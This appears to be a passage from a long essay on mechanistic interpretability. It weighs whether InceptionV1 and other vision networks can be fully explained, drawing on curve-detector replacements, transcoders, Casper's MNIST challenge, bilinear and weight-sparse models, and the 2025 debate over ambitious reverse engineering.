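The artificial neurons approximate the natural ones on computer-drawn curves of various radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the rules produce curve detectors, but drawn curves are also where a hand-written curve detector is most likely to succeed. Photographs are harder for the hand-written network, which works in greyscale and handles poorly the changes in colour and texture that barely affect the natural detectors.

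For example, if a red berry is in front of an equally bright green leaf, the boundary between them disappears in greyscale. The hand-written detectors then have nothing to respond to, while the natural detectors can still use the difference in colour. According to the contribution notes in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata also studied how InceptionV1's shape neurons take in increasingly sophisticated texture information from layer to layer. The short program leaves out much of this texture processing, which may account for a good part of the 50,000 parameters.

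### Putting the hand-written neurons into InceptionV1

The team also tried replacing InceptionV1's curve neurons with the hand-written detectors, a preliminary test that Christiano discusses in *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*. Setting the neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 3.3%, and using the detectors instead recovered about half of that loss. If the 3.3% means percentage points and accuracy started near 69%, it fell to about 65.7% without the neurons and rose to about 67.4% with the detectors.

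Christiano's first reservation is that the sample was small enough for the result to be noise. He doubts that the whole effect is noise, but thinks its true size could be very different. He doesn't give the number of images, so the best we can do is work out how much the number would matter. For an accuracy p measured on n images:

```
standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

n = 1,000      √( 0.69 × 0.31 / 1,000 )  = 0.0146   (about 1.5 points)
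n = 50,000     √( 0.69 × 0.31 / 50,000 ) = 0.0021   (about 0.2 points)
```

The hand-written detectors recovered about 1.65 points of accuracy. On 1,000 images, that is barely more than the standard error of a single accuracy measurement. The comparison is more precise if both versions of the network classify the same images, because an unusually hard sample then lowers both accuracies. The difference between them then depends only on the images that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

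Suppose the hand-written detectors correct a wrong label on 5% of images and make a correct label wrong on 3.35%, for a net gain of 1.65 points. On 1,000 images, the standard error of that gain is about 0.9 points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 3.4 points, or from slight harm to complete recovery. On the full validation set of 50,000 images, the standard error is about 0.13 points, and the interval would run from about 1.4 to 1.9 points, or 42% to 58% of the loss. Repeating the swap on the full set would therefore remove most of this uncertainty and take very little computing.

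Christiano's second reservation is about the comparison with zero, and a larger sample would not answer it. Zeroing may do so much damage that even a replacement that only crudely resembles the original statistically would repair half of it. For example, a later neuron might receive an average input of 2 from the curve detectors and have learned a bias of −2 to compensate. Zeroing the curve detectors would lower this neuron's input by 2 on average. A replacement that always output the detectors' average values would correct that shift without detecting any curves.

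The team could check for this with deliberately wrong detectors, for example by connecting each hand-written detector in place of the one at right angles to it. The overall level of activity would stay about the same, but the information about orientation would be wrong. If these detectors also recovered half of the loss, the original result would be almost no evidence that the researchers had understood the curve circuit. If they recovered none of it, the original result would look much stronger than Christiano feared.

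He would also learn much more from a replacement that worked at least as well as the original. That seems right to me, because many rough approximations could recover half the loss but few could recover all of it.

 

Christiano nevertheless considers replacement the right goal. He thinks a swap with no loss of performance would be much stronger evidence than researchers have for anything else they believe about neural networks. He also notes that the team put little effort into this experiment and listed obvious improvements, such as adding colour, so he expects more work to give cleaner results.

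### Finishing the job

For someone entering alignment research, Christiano recommends "finishing the job" on curve detectors, then doing the same for another neuron of similar complexity. He mainly worries that the work would be quite hard and that other researchers would not appreciate it enough.

He would make the task easier by letting researchers change the architecture and consult the original network, both of which the team ruled out. They could then use, for example, an explicit formula for how well a set of line segments fits a circle. They might also run both versions on photographs, collect the positions where the activations differ most, find that many involve coloured boundaries, add colour to the rebuilt version and repeat the process.

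A researcher making repeated corrections could add a special case for every disagreement until the program matched the original network closely but nobody could follow it. Christiano accepts that deciding whether the result still counts as understood would take more subtle judgement. Researchers could guard against accumulating special cases by testing each version on photographs not used to make the corrections, where such a collection should do worse than a correct general rule.

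He also suggests replacing a single curve detector instead of all ten. Researchers would rely less on symmetry, but the effect on accuracy would be harder to measure. If the ten detectors contributed equally and independently, zeroing one would lower accuracy by about 0.33 points. If that changed whether the label was right on 1% of images, the standard error of the measured drop on the full validation set would be about 0.04 points. Researchers could easily distinguish a complete recovery from none, but not a recovery of 90% from one of 100%. Comparing the two networks' probabilities for each label would be more precise, because these can change when the top label doesn't.

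It is unclear whether anyone has completed the replacement. In later work on InceptionV1's curves, Gorton looked for more features and did not try to replace any neurons. Gorton found extra curve features that a replacement for the ten neurons would not cover, so replacing everything InceptionV1 does with curves would be a larger task.

### An automatic account of a vision transformer

Rebuilding a whole network by hand would take a very long time at the pace of the work on curve detectors. Several groups therefore build *replacement models*, in which learned, sparse features replace some of the original network's activations or parts. Most of this work uses transformers rather than convolutional networks like InceptionV1.

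A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers, called a token. It usually has one more token, called CLS, that collects information about the whole image. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both modules add their output to the token instead of overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream.

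Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, describe the residual stream in terms of features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the stream after each layer of three models: an ordinary supervised transformer (ViT), CLIP (trained on images with captions) and DINOv2 (trained on images alone). They treated each feature as a node in a graph and connected it to the features of the next layer. An error node in each layer holds whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

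To decide which connections matter for a particular image, the researchers estimate the importance of each:

```
importance of u → d  =  change in the class score per unit of d
                      × change in d per unit of u
                      × (activation of u − its median activation)
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for green has an activation of 3 on an image of a green apple and a median activation of 0.5. Each unit of it adds 0.4 to a feature for green fruit, and each unit of the green fruit feature adds 2 to the score for "Granny Smith". The importance of the connection between the two features is 2 × 0.4 × (3 − 0.5) = 2. The first two factors are gradients, which describe small changes around this one image, so the estimate can be wrong for large changes.

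The program starts in the last layer and keeps the k features with the greatest effect on the class score. In the layer before, it keeps the k features with the greatest total effect on those it has already kept, and so on back to the first layer. Averaging each feature over all the tokens makes the calculation about 200 times faster, so it takes a few seconds per image. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and correcting them improved the circuits. For CLIP, this raised the faithfulness score from 52.2% to 82.3%.

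In a circuit for a Granny Smith apple, green features dominate layers 0 to 5. Round shapes appear by layer 6 and round fruits by layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9 and continues to the end. The method can also trace a single feature instead of a class. In the supervised transformer, colour contrasts feed a line detector, lines feed a curve detector, and curves and lines feed a more complex curve detector. This closely resembles the recipe that Olah's program used for InceptionV1, even though the two architectures are very different.

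### What the residual replacement model keeps and leaves out

Kim and colleagues report that circuits of dictionary features have faithfulness scores of 94.1% for the supervised transformer, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. Circuits of randomly chosen features score between 27% and 30%. Circuits of neurons, found in the same models with the same method, score only 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4%, so dictionary features produce much more faithful circuits than neurons do.

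These percentages measure how much of the score for one class remains when the program keeps the circuit's features and sets the others to their medians. They combine results for circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, with each result capped at 100%. So 94.1% doesn't mean that a rebuilt transformer would classify 94.1% of images as the original does.

The paper also reports two accuracies, 0.849 and 0.848, from a different experiment. The researchers looked for misleading features in the circuits of seven ImageNet classes, such as graffiti for "freight car", and ablated one for each class. Accuracy hardly changed, and the model got better at distinguishing images that contained only the misleading feature from images of the real object. This confirms that the circuits can identify features that affect the label, but the experiment did not test how well a network built only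 from the circuits would perform.

The method doesn't produce a network that can run without the original. The original attention modules and MLPs still do the computing, and the graph records how changes in one layer's features affect the next layer's. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures these modules' roles only indirectly and doesn't explain what the modules do. In terms of the curve circuit, they have found that line features feed into curve features, but have not written down the rule that computes curves from lines.

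Averaging over tokens also discards their positions. A circuit for a car could show that wheels and windows both contribute, but not that the wheels have to be below the windows. Kim and colleagues consider many interactions between neighbouring patches redundant, but accept that some may be important.

The activation in the error nodes may be a more serious gap in the explanation. Kim and colleagues chose autoencoders that left less than 15% of the stream's squared size unexplained. In the Granny Smith circuit, they found that the error term appears to play a significant role between layers 0 and 1 and between layers 8 and 9, where the specific Granny Smith feature appears. Part of the circuit's last and most important step therefore comes from activation that nobody has interpreted, even though the path from green to round to apple looks complete.

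### Swapping all the MLPs at once

Transcoders come closer to an actual rebuild because they can replace an MLP in the running network, predicting its output from its input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version that also tracks the part of the output each transcoder misses, as analysts can with a sparse autoencoder. To measure how good the replacement is, however, researchers have to leave that part out and let the errors spread through the network.

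Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, did this with two versions of CLIP. Their transcoders work across layers, which means that the prediction for one MLP can draw on features from all the layers before it as well as its own. The versions differ in patch size. ViT-B/32 uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the text of each class name. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, with transcoders that apply a learned threshold to each feature, the accuracies were:

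| MLPs replaced | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.42% | 84.34% |
| Last two | 80.38% | 84.40% |
| Last five | 80.18% | 84.28% |
| Last nine | 75.12% | 83.00% |
| All twelve | 71.60% | 83.12% |

Replacing the last five MLPs with transcoders barely lowers accuracy in either model. Replacing all twelve lowers it by only 1.2 points in ViT-B/16 but by nearly nine in ViT-B/32. Chatzoudis and colleagues suspect that larger patches are harder to approximate because each token holds more information. The transcoder's design matters just as much. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell to 70.78% with a transcoder that keeps the 128 features of largest absolute value.

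The damage comes almost entirely from the patch tokens. When the researchers replaced the MLPs only for the CLS token, accuracy stayed close to the original in every layer range. They suggest that this token draws on many layers, so an error in one of them has less effect. The late layers may be easy to replace because few attention modules come after them. CLIP takes its final answer from the CLS token, so an error in a patch token affects the label only if a later attention module carries it there.

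A network can also keep most of its accuracy while changing many of its answers. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), replacing all twelve of CLIP's MLPs with transcoders lowered accuracy on images of icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%, but it changed the top label for 9.8% of the images.

Even the best of these results rebuilds only part of the network, because all the attention modules are still the original ones. It's also unclear how much of the result counts as explanation. The transcoders were trained to reproduce the MLPs' behaviour, rather than built from an understanding of what the MLPs do, so they could work perfectly without anyone knowing what any of their features means.

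In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how well a language model works when part of it is rebuilt from written explanations. They replaced one of the model's feedforward networks (also called MLPs) with a transcoder and used an automated system to write an explanation of each of the transcoder's neurons. A second language model then predicted each neuron's activation from the explanation and the surrounding text, and the researchers fed these predictions into the rest of the transcoder. The first model's loss rose by about as much as when they replaced the transcoder's output with zeros. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder.

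Errors on rare features may be one reason. The CLIP transcoders that keep 128 features per token choose them from 12,288, which is 16 times the 768 numbers in a token. The other 12,160 should be inactive. A predictor that wrongly activated just 1% of those would add about 122 false features, nearly as many as the real ones. An explanation that is right about a feature 99% of the time can therefore still be useless for rebuilding a layer.

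Paulo and Belrose conclude that substantially better performance would require more detailed explanations. They studied one layer of a language model, so their result doesn't prove the same for a vision model. But it makes the curve experiment look more impressive, because there a person set the weights from their own understanding and the network recovered some of its accuracy.

### How errors add up over nine modules

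InceptionV1 has nine Inception modules in sequence. Suppose researchers rebuild each module, and the network keeps 95% of its accuracy when they replace any one with its rebuilt version. If the losses compound, replacing all nine would keep 0.95⁹ ≈ 63%, so an accuracy of 69% would fall to about 43%. To keep 95% overall, each module would have to keep about 99.4%.

Multiplying the modules' success rates is correct only if the modules fail independently. Suppose each of the nine rebuilt modules, used alone, causes errors on 5% of the images that the original network classifies correctly. The fully rebuilt network would still classify 95% of those images correctly if every module failed on the same ones, perhaps because they are unusual, but only 55% if no two modules failed on the same image. Both figures assume that the full rebuild fails on an image exactly when at least one module would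 have caused an error alone, which may not be true.

Some errors don't change the predicted label. If a neuron's input should be −2 and an error raises it to −1.5, the ReLU outputs zero in both cases. Errors from different modules can also cancel, and a small error in the class scores doesn't change the label if the right class is well ahead. These effects can be large. In the icon experiment, the transcoders explained an average of 92.2% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs. Multiplying that over twelve layers gives 38%, but CLIP kept 98% of its accuracy. Explained variance and accuracy measure different things, so multiplying reconstruction scores is a poor way to predict accuracy.

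Transformers may tolerate errors in rebuilt parts especially well, because the residual stream carries earlier information past each MLP. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so each module receives only the previous module's output, and an error in a rebuilt module affects all later modules. The good results for CLIP may therefore not carry over to InceptionV1, even if the rebuilt parts are equally accurate.

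Losses can also be worse than multiplication predicts. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained their transcoders on activations from the original model, but in the full replacement each transcoder receives the slightly wrong outputs of those before it, and it may respond badly to inputs that never occurred in training. Adversarial examples show how much a small change in the wrong direction can matter. Tests on single modules would also miss losses hidden by redundancy. If two modules carry the same information and the network needs only one of them, replacing either with a bad copy does no harm, but replacing both could ruin the result.

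Researchers could reduce the build-up of errors by training each replacement on the outputs of the earlier ones. The later replacements would then learn to correct the earlier ones' mistakes, which would improve accuracy. But those corrections would have no counterpart in InceptionV1, so an analyst studying the later replacements would partly be studying computation that the original network doesn't perform.

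The curve experiment suggests how far hand-written parts are from being precise enough. If losses multiply across modules, a rebuild that keeps 95% of InceptionV1's accuracy can lose only about 0.6% in each module. The hand-written curve detectors replaced ten of the 480 neurons in mixed3b, and if the measured recovery is about right, the network still lost 1.65 percentage points, or 2.4% of its accuracy. That is about four times what the whole module can lose.

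## Would a complete explanation be short enough to follow, and do simpler networks help?

The hand-written program for curve detectors was short partly because it left out colour and most of the texture. If researchers kept adding such details until their hand-written version of every part of InceptionV1 worked as well as the original, the explanation might be as long as the list of weights and no easier to follow.

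Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think this is a serious possibility. They point out that students can understand the code that defines a network that learns to recognise objects, which can be fewer than 100 lines long. But training then sets millions of weights, and neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the network uses those weights to distinguish a cat from a dog.

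### Tic-tac-toe, Go and photographs

Their argument is about compressibility. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows just three rules is unbeatable. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. Someone who has learned any small set of Go rules still has a lot to gain from the rest, so a short rulebook always leaves out much of what a strong player knows.

Lillicrap and Kording think recognising photographs is more like Go, because so many facts about the world are arbitrary. For example, no general principle implies that balloons can be rubber or foil, or that children and clowns often hold them. A classifier has to learn such facts one by one, and any description that worked as well as the classifier would have to include them.

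As evidence, they cite attempts to compress trained networks, in which researchers could not readily reduce ImageNet classifiers below about 100,000 free parameters. That was the limit of 2019 methods, and a shorter description may exist. Even 100,000 parameters is less discouraging than it sounds. InceptionV1 has 7 million, 70 times as many. At one minute per parameter, a person would need about 1,700 hours to go through 100,000, which is less than a working year, but 58 working years to go through 7 million.

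However, Lillicrap and Kording stress that people can't understand the compressed networks either. Compression removes redundancy, and redundancy often helps readers. A program with comments and long variable names takes up more space than a compressed copy, but is much easier to follow. A readable description can't be shorter than the shortest possible one, and it could be far longer.

One suggestion is to describe how a network learns, by giving its architecture, loss and learning rule. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) points out that this leaves out the training data, which are not compact. InceptionV1's 7 million parameters take up about 28 megabytes at four bytes each. The 1.2 million training photographs take up about 180 gigabytes at one byte per colour value, so a description that included them would be more than 6,000 times as long as the network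 itself. It also wouldn't explain why a particular photograph gets the label "husky".

### Structure that shortens the explanation

The explanation of InceptionV1's early layers can clearly be shortened, because many neurons there are rotated copies of one another and can be described together. Olah estimates that this shortens it by a factor of up to fifty. But this is weak evidence against Lillicrap and Kording, because their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a balloon looks like, and edges and curves follow from geometry. The later layers are a better test, and geometry shortens the explanation only a little there.

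*200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field, suggests looking for families in the later layers whose members have related meanings. Suppose all the detectors for dog breeds shared one wiring plan that combined ten traits, such as ear shape and fur length. An analyst could describe the plan once and add a table of traits, which would have 1,180 entries for 118 breeds. This would be much shorter than the weights, but no further principle could shorten the table because its entries would be arbitrary facts.

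The curve detectors also fit the pattern Lillicrap and Kording describe for Go. A few rules about tangents may recover about half the accuracy the neurons contribute, and the rest probably depends on many smaller rules about colour and texture.

Olah expects a complete explanation to be very long and doesn't regard that as a failure. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of his thinking, he imagines translating a network into code that might be as large as the Linux kernel, yet faithful to the network and understandable. Lillicrap and Kording, by contrast, treat compactness as necessary for meaningful understanding, at least so far. I think Olah's view is more convincing. Programmers can find, read and change the part of the Linux kernel that matters for a given problem without remembering the rest, because its parts are fairly separate. So the total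 length of an explanation of InceptionV1 matters less than whether the network divides into parts that make sense one at a time.

### Hours of work for 10,000 neurons

Explaining every neuron could still take too long. The total depends almost entirely on how much time each neuron needs, so it is worth trying several values. With 2,000 working hours in a year, one person would need:

| Time per neuron | Total for 10,000 neurons | Working years |
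|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,667 hours | 0.8 |
| 8 hours | 80,000 hours | 40 |
| 80 hours | 800,000 hours | 400 |

In ten minutes, a researcher can look at some pictures and write down a guess, and many neurons in the catalogue of early vision received about that much study. A day might be enough to test a neuron whose inputs are already clear. Forty working years would take a team of 20 two years, which is expensive but feasible. A neuron as hard to explain as the curve detectors would take far longer than a day.

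Grouping neurons into families would help less than you might expect from the fifty-fold figure. If grouping reduced the 1,056 neurons of early vision tenfold and the other 8,944 twofold, about 4,600 distinct neurons would remain. At a day per neuron, explaining them would take about 18 working years instead of 40.

Now suppose a program proposes an explanation for every neuron, a researcher checks each one in 15 minutes, and a fifth of them fail and need a full day of work each. The checks take 2,500 hours and the failures take 16,000, or about nine working years in total. If half of the explanations fail, the total rises to 21 years. Automation therefore saves a lot of time only if most of its explanations are good enough to keep, and the written explanations that Paulo and Belrose used to rebuild part of a language model were not good enough.

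Sparse autoencoders would add to the work, because 16 dictionary entries per neuron, as in Bozoukov's work, would mean 160,000 features to explain. At the same rates, with a fifth of the explanations failing, this would take 148 working years. The features might be easier to explain than neurons, and a failure rate of 2% would reduce the total to 33 years. None of these estimates includes explaining the weights between the features.

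In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Christiano is relaxed about the amount of labor involved. He thinks there is a very good chance that, at worst, researchers could eventually automate the literal steps a person takes to understand a network, efficiently enough for even the largest models. He sees the lack of good explanations for small pieces as the real bottleneck. The estimates above support him in one respect, because 40 working years would be a reasonable amount of labor if anyone knew how to explain a typical later neuron in a day.

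### A hidden rule in a digit classifier

A much smaller network should need a much shorter explanation. In February 2023, Stephen Casper of MIT set a challenge to test whether researchers could explain a network they had not picked. He made up a rule that divided the images in MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale handwritten digits, into two classes. He then trained a small convolutional network on those labels and published the network but not the rule. The network classified 95.58% of the test images correctly. Casper also provided a hint, a picture of a handwritten 1.

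The winners, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), describe their solution in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*. They started with the network's last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons, and plotted its activations along the two directions in which they varied most. The points formed a V, with images from one class near the corner and images from the other along the two arms.

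Feature visualizations suggested a reason. Some neurons responded to the 1 in the hint, and others to its negative, with light and dark swapped. By the final count, 48 neurons detected the 1, 31 detected the negative and 121 did nothing useful. The network predicted class 1 if either group fired strongly enough, and class 0 otherwise.

From this, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out a rule. If x_i is the brightness of pixel i in an image and t_i is the same pixel's brightness in the hint, both from 0 to 1, the rule multiplies each x_i by (t_i − 0.5) and adds up the products. Images with an intermediate total belong to class 0, and those with a high or low total belong to class 1.

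Casper's actual rule looks different. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he reveals that he had added up the absolute differences between an image and the hint, then assigned images at a middling distance to class 0 and the others to class 1. But the two rules are nearly the same:

```
distance  =  Σ |x_i − t_i|
          =  Σ t_i  −  2 · Σ x_i · (t_i − 0.5)      if every t_i is 0 or 1
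```

The first sum on the second line is the same for every image, so an intermediate distance gives an intermediate total. The rules differ only because some pixels in the hint are grey.

The recovered rule gave the same label as the network for 96.2% of images. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn suggest that the other 3.8% are probably the network's own errors. That is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in the explanation. Casper's true rule agrees with the network on 95.58% of the test images, so the recovered rule does about as well as a perfect description of the task, and may predict hardly any of the network's mistakes. (The comparison is rough, because the two percentages probably come from different images.)

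The evidence about the neurons is stronger. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first set the detectors for the negative to zero, but this moved almost every image into class 1 because the detectors' resting level is below zero. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its lowest value on any image. For images closer to the negative, ablating its detectors reduced performance to chance, while ablating the detectors for the 1 had almost no effect. The reverse held for images closer to the 1.

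They also used causal scrubbing, which replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on another image that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. When they did this to all the neurons at once, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same, so the explanation doesn't account for the rest.

The solution also doesn't explain how the earlier layers build the detectors. It covers the last hidden layer and the weights from it to the two classes. An equivalent account of InceptionV1 would describe the final features and how they affect the labels, but not how the network computes those features from the pixels.

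Casper called the result a clear win for this kind of research and had expected the challenge to last longer. He also regretted giving the hint, because it let one person find the rule by experimenting with the network, without any circuit analysis. So finding the rule is weaker evidence for the method than the ablations are.

### A short rule that the network never learned

In Casper's second challenge, a one-layer transformer was trained to sort pairs of whole numbers into two classes defined by a rule of about ten lines of code. After training on half of the possible pairs, it classified 97.27% of the others correctly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network produced its labels but did not recover the rule. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover it from the network, because the network had not learned it.

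Casper concluded that the network had mostly interpolated from nearby examples. He thinks many networks work this way, and he expects only very limited progress towards thorough explanations of realistic ones. The example shows that a short rule for a task doesn't guarantee a short explanation of a network that performs it. But the training set contained half of all the pairs, so almost every new pair had close neighbours. Photographs are much further apart, pixel by pixel, so an ImageNet classifier has to compute useful features before it can interpolate between them. The curve detectors are evidence that InceptionV1 computes such features.

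Even very small networks can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, from the research organisation ARC, presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had interpreted. ARC requires an explanation to give an estimate of the model's loss derived from how the model works, so a list of neuron names would not qualify. In practice, ARC compares the accuracy of that estimate with what one could learn by using the same amount of computing to run the model on samples.

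### The valley of confused abstractions

According to an account of Olah's views, very simple models such as linear regression are easy to interpret, but somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on confused ones that only roughly match. More capable models can represent clear concepts, so they become easier to interpret again until around human level, when their concepts may stay clear but become alien to people. Christiano calls the dip in interpretability for smaller models Olah's "Valley of Confused Abstractions".

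Olah's main example is that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older and less accurate AlexNet. If he is right, an MNIST network might be a worse choice than InceptionV1 despite being smaller. But a comparison of two networks with different architectures can't establish a general trend, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that none of the newer networks they tested was easier for people to interpret than InceptionV1.

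Christiano is a bit sceptical of the valley and expects the work to be easier on smaller models in general. He worries that as models grow, their clearest parts get clearer while their most obscure parts get more obscure. Researchers who moved to larger models too soon would have more good examples to show, but they would find it harder to explain the most obscure neurons, which matter most for a complete explanation.

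He isn't enthusiastic about MNIST either. He thinks there is a good chance that such projects would only clarify what it means to "understand" something like a linear regression, though he defers somewhat to Olah, who has worked with tiny models. Casper's challenge partly supports his view, because the network compared each image with one template, which is close to a linear calculation followed by two thresholds. Recognising ten digits is harder, and Lillicrap and Kording noted that even ordinary MNIST classifiers had not been easy to compress into a form people could read.

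### A layer that multiplies instead of thresholding

Researchers can also change the network to make it easier to explain. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) uses bilinear layers, which have no ReLU. With a ReLU, an analyst has to work out which neurons are active before interpreting the weights. A bilinear layer applies two grids of weights, W and V, to the same input x and multiplies the results entry by entry to give (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

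In a layer with two inputs and one output, where W has the row (1, 1) and V has the row (1, −1), the output is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². For the input (3, 2), the output is 5 × 1 = 5, which equals 9 − 4. The same formula applies to every input, without separate cases for active and inactive neurons.

With more inputs, every output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. The weights of these products form an interaction matrix, whose entry in row i and column j says how much the product of inputs i and j contributes. A class score is a weighted sum of the layer's outputs, so each class has an interaction matrix too:

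```
output a:           (w_a · x)(v_a · x)  =  xᵀ (w_a v_aᵀ) x
score for class c:  xᵀ Q_c x,    with  Q_c = Σ_a p_ca · w_a v_aᵀ
rewritten:          xᵀ Q_c x  =  λ_1 (u_1 · x)² + λ_2 (u_2 · x)² + ...
```

Here w_a and v_a are the rows of W and V for output a, and p_ca is the weight from that output to class c. Inputs i and j have the same product in either order, so the analyst can replace the two corresponding entries of Q_c with their average without changing any score. The matrix is then symmetric, so the last line follows from the spectral theorem. The u's are perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, and each λ is an eigenvalue that measures how strongly its direction counts for or against the class. In the small example, the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1.

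In a shallow image classifier, the analyst can convert each eigenvector back into one number per pixel and display the result as a picture. The formula squares the match between this picture and the input image, so an image that matches the picture's negative scores as high as one that matches the picture itself.

Pearce and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images. Each digit in the MNIST network has 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction matter. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive, but generally detect signs of another digit, such as an upward curve at the top right. In the clothing network, the important patterns for trousers include the gap between the legs.

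Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by 0.01%. If a handful means ten, nearly everything that affects the network's accuracy is described by 100 pictures and 100 eigenvalues, which someone could look through in an afternoon. The analysis also explains individual labels. For example, the network classified one badly drawn 5 correctly mainly because negative eigenvectors suppressed the other digits even more than they suppressed the 5.

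This is probably the closest anyone has come to a complete and readable explanation of an image classifier, but the images are very simple. The method guarantees that the eigenvectors add up to the network's score, but it doesn't guarantee that they mean anything. In networks trained without added noise, the eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. They described those networks accurately, but the solution the networks had learned was messy. Pearce and colleagues also warn that an eigenvector may combine several unrelated things, and that forcing the eigenvectors to be perpendicular could make this worse.

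Depth is a bigger obstacle. The output contains products of two inputs after one bilinear layer, four after two layers, and 1,024 after ten. Nobody could read a deep network's formula directly, so the analyst has to work layer by layer and needs meaningful features between layers. Pearce and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to look for these features in language models, so the problems with dictionaries return.

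They also tried Casper's task. A bilinear network trained on his labels had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the hidden template, with no need for a hint or the data. That is impressive, but squaring is especially well suited to a rule that treats an image and its negative alike. The method also doesn't work on Casper's original network, so they explained a new one instead.

Bilinear networks seem only slightly less capable, though the figures come from a small language model. With the same amount of training data, the bilinear version ended with a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, a common alternative. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the same loss. With the same training time, the difference almost disappeared. This work doesn't include an equivalent figure for a bilinear classifier trained on ImageNet, so it is unclear how much capability a network like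 InceptionV1 would lose.

### Networks made mostly of zeros

Another approach is to remove most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Because each neuron has so few connections, the network is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

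They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could perform it with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention module copies the result to the end of the text. A second circuit, which closes nested lists of brackets, averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. It did, even in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new error is much better evidence for an explanation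 than matching the network on familiar inputs.

The researchers spent roughly a day analysing each of three circuits by hand, but they chose three that looked simple. The larger circuits were less tidy. The bracket circuit's components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts omitted from the description have another 1,217. In the more complex circuits, concepts are still spread over several neurons that also do other things.

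The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If the same were true of image classifiers, a network that normally trains in a day would need between three months and nearly three years on the same hardware. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. InceptionV1 is smaller than that, so its size alone would not rule it out, but the results for Python code don't show how well the method would work on photographs.

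A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary dense models. This comes closer to Olah's second definition, a theory of every parameter, than most work on neurons does.

Sparse training produces a new network, so it doesn't explain the existing one. To get around this, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to produce the other type. A second test worked less well, and they describe both as preliminary.

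Parameter decomposition instead writes the weights of an existing network as a sum of simpler components, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. Suppose a layer's weights are the sum of one component that detects wheels and another that detects feathers. For a photograph of a car, an analyst could remove the feather component without changing the result. Researchers hope to divide the network by what it computes, whereas a sparse autoencoder divides it by what it represents. Gao and colleagues cite two versions of the method, by Braun and others and by Bushnaq and others, but report no results for image classifiers. The curve circuits would be a good first test, because a successful decomposition should find components that match the known rules about tangents.

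### The dispute over full understanding

In late 2025, researchers disagreed publicly about whether to keep aiming for complete explanations. On 1 December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on test tasks. It starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and advises researchers to design new ones only when those fail.

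Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had explained his doubts in an interview that July. The idea of fully understanding a model "hasn’t really panned out", according to the excerpts in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He said models are messy in too many ways for researchers ever to offer the robust guarantees some people want. In a summary, his interviewer, Wiblin, suggests the more modest goal of picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and relying on other techniques for the rest.

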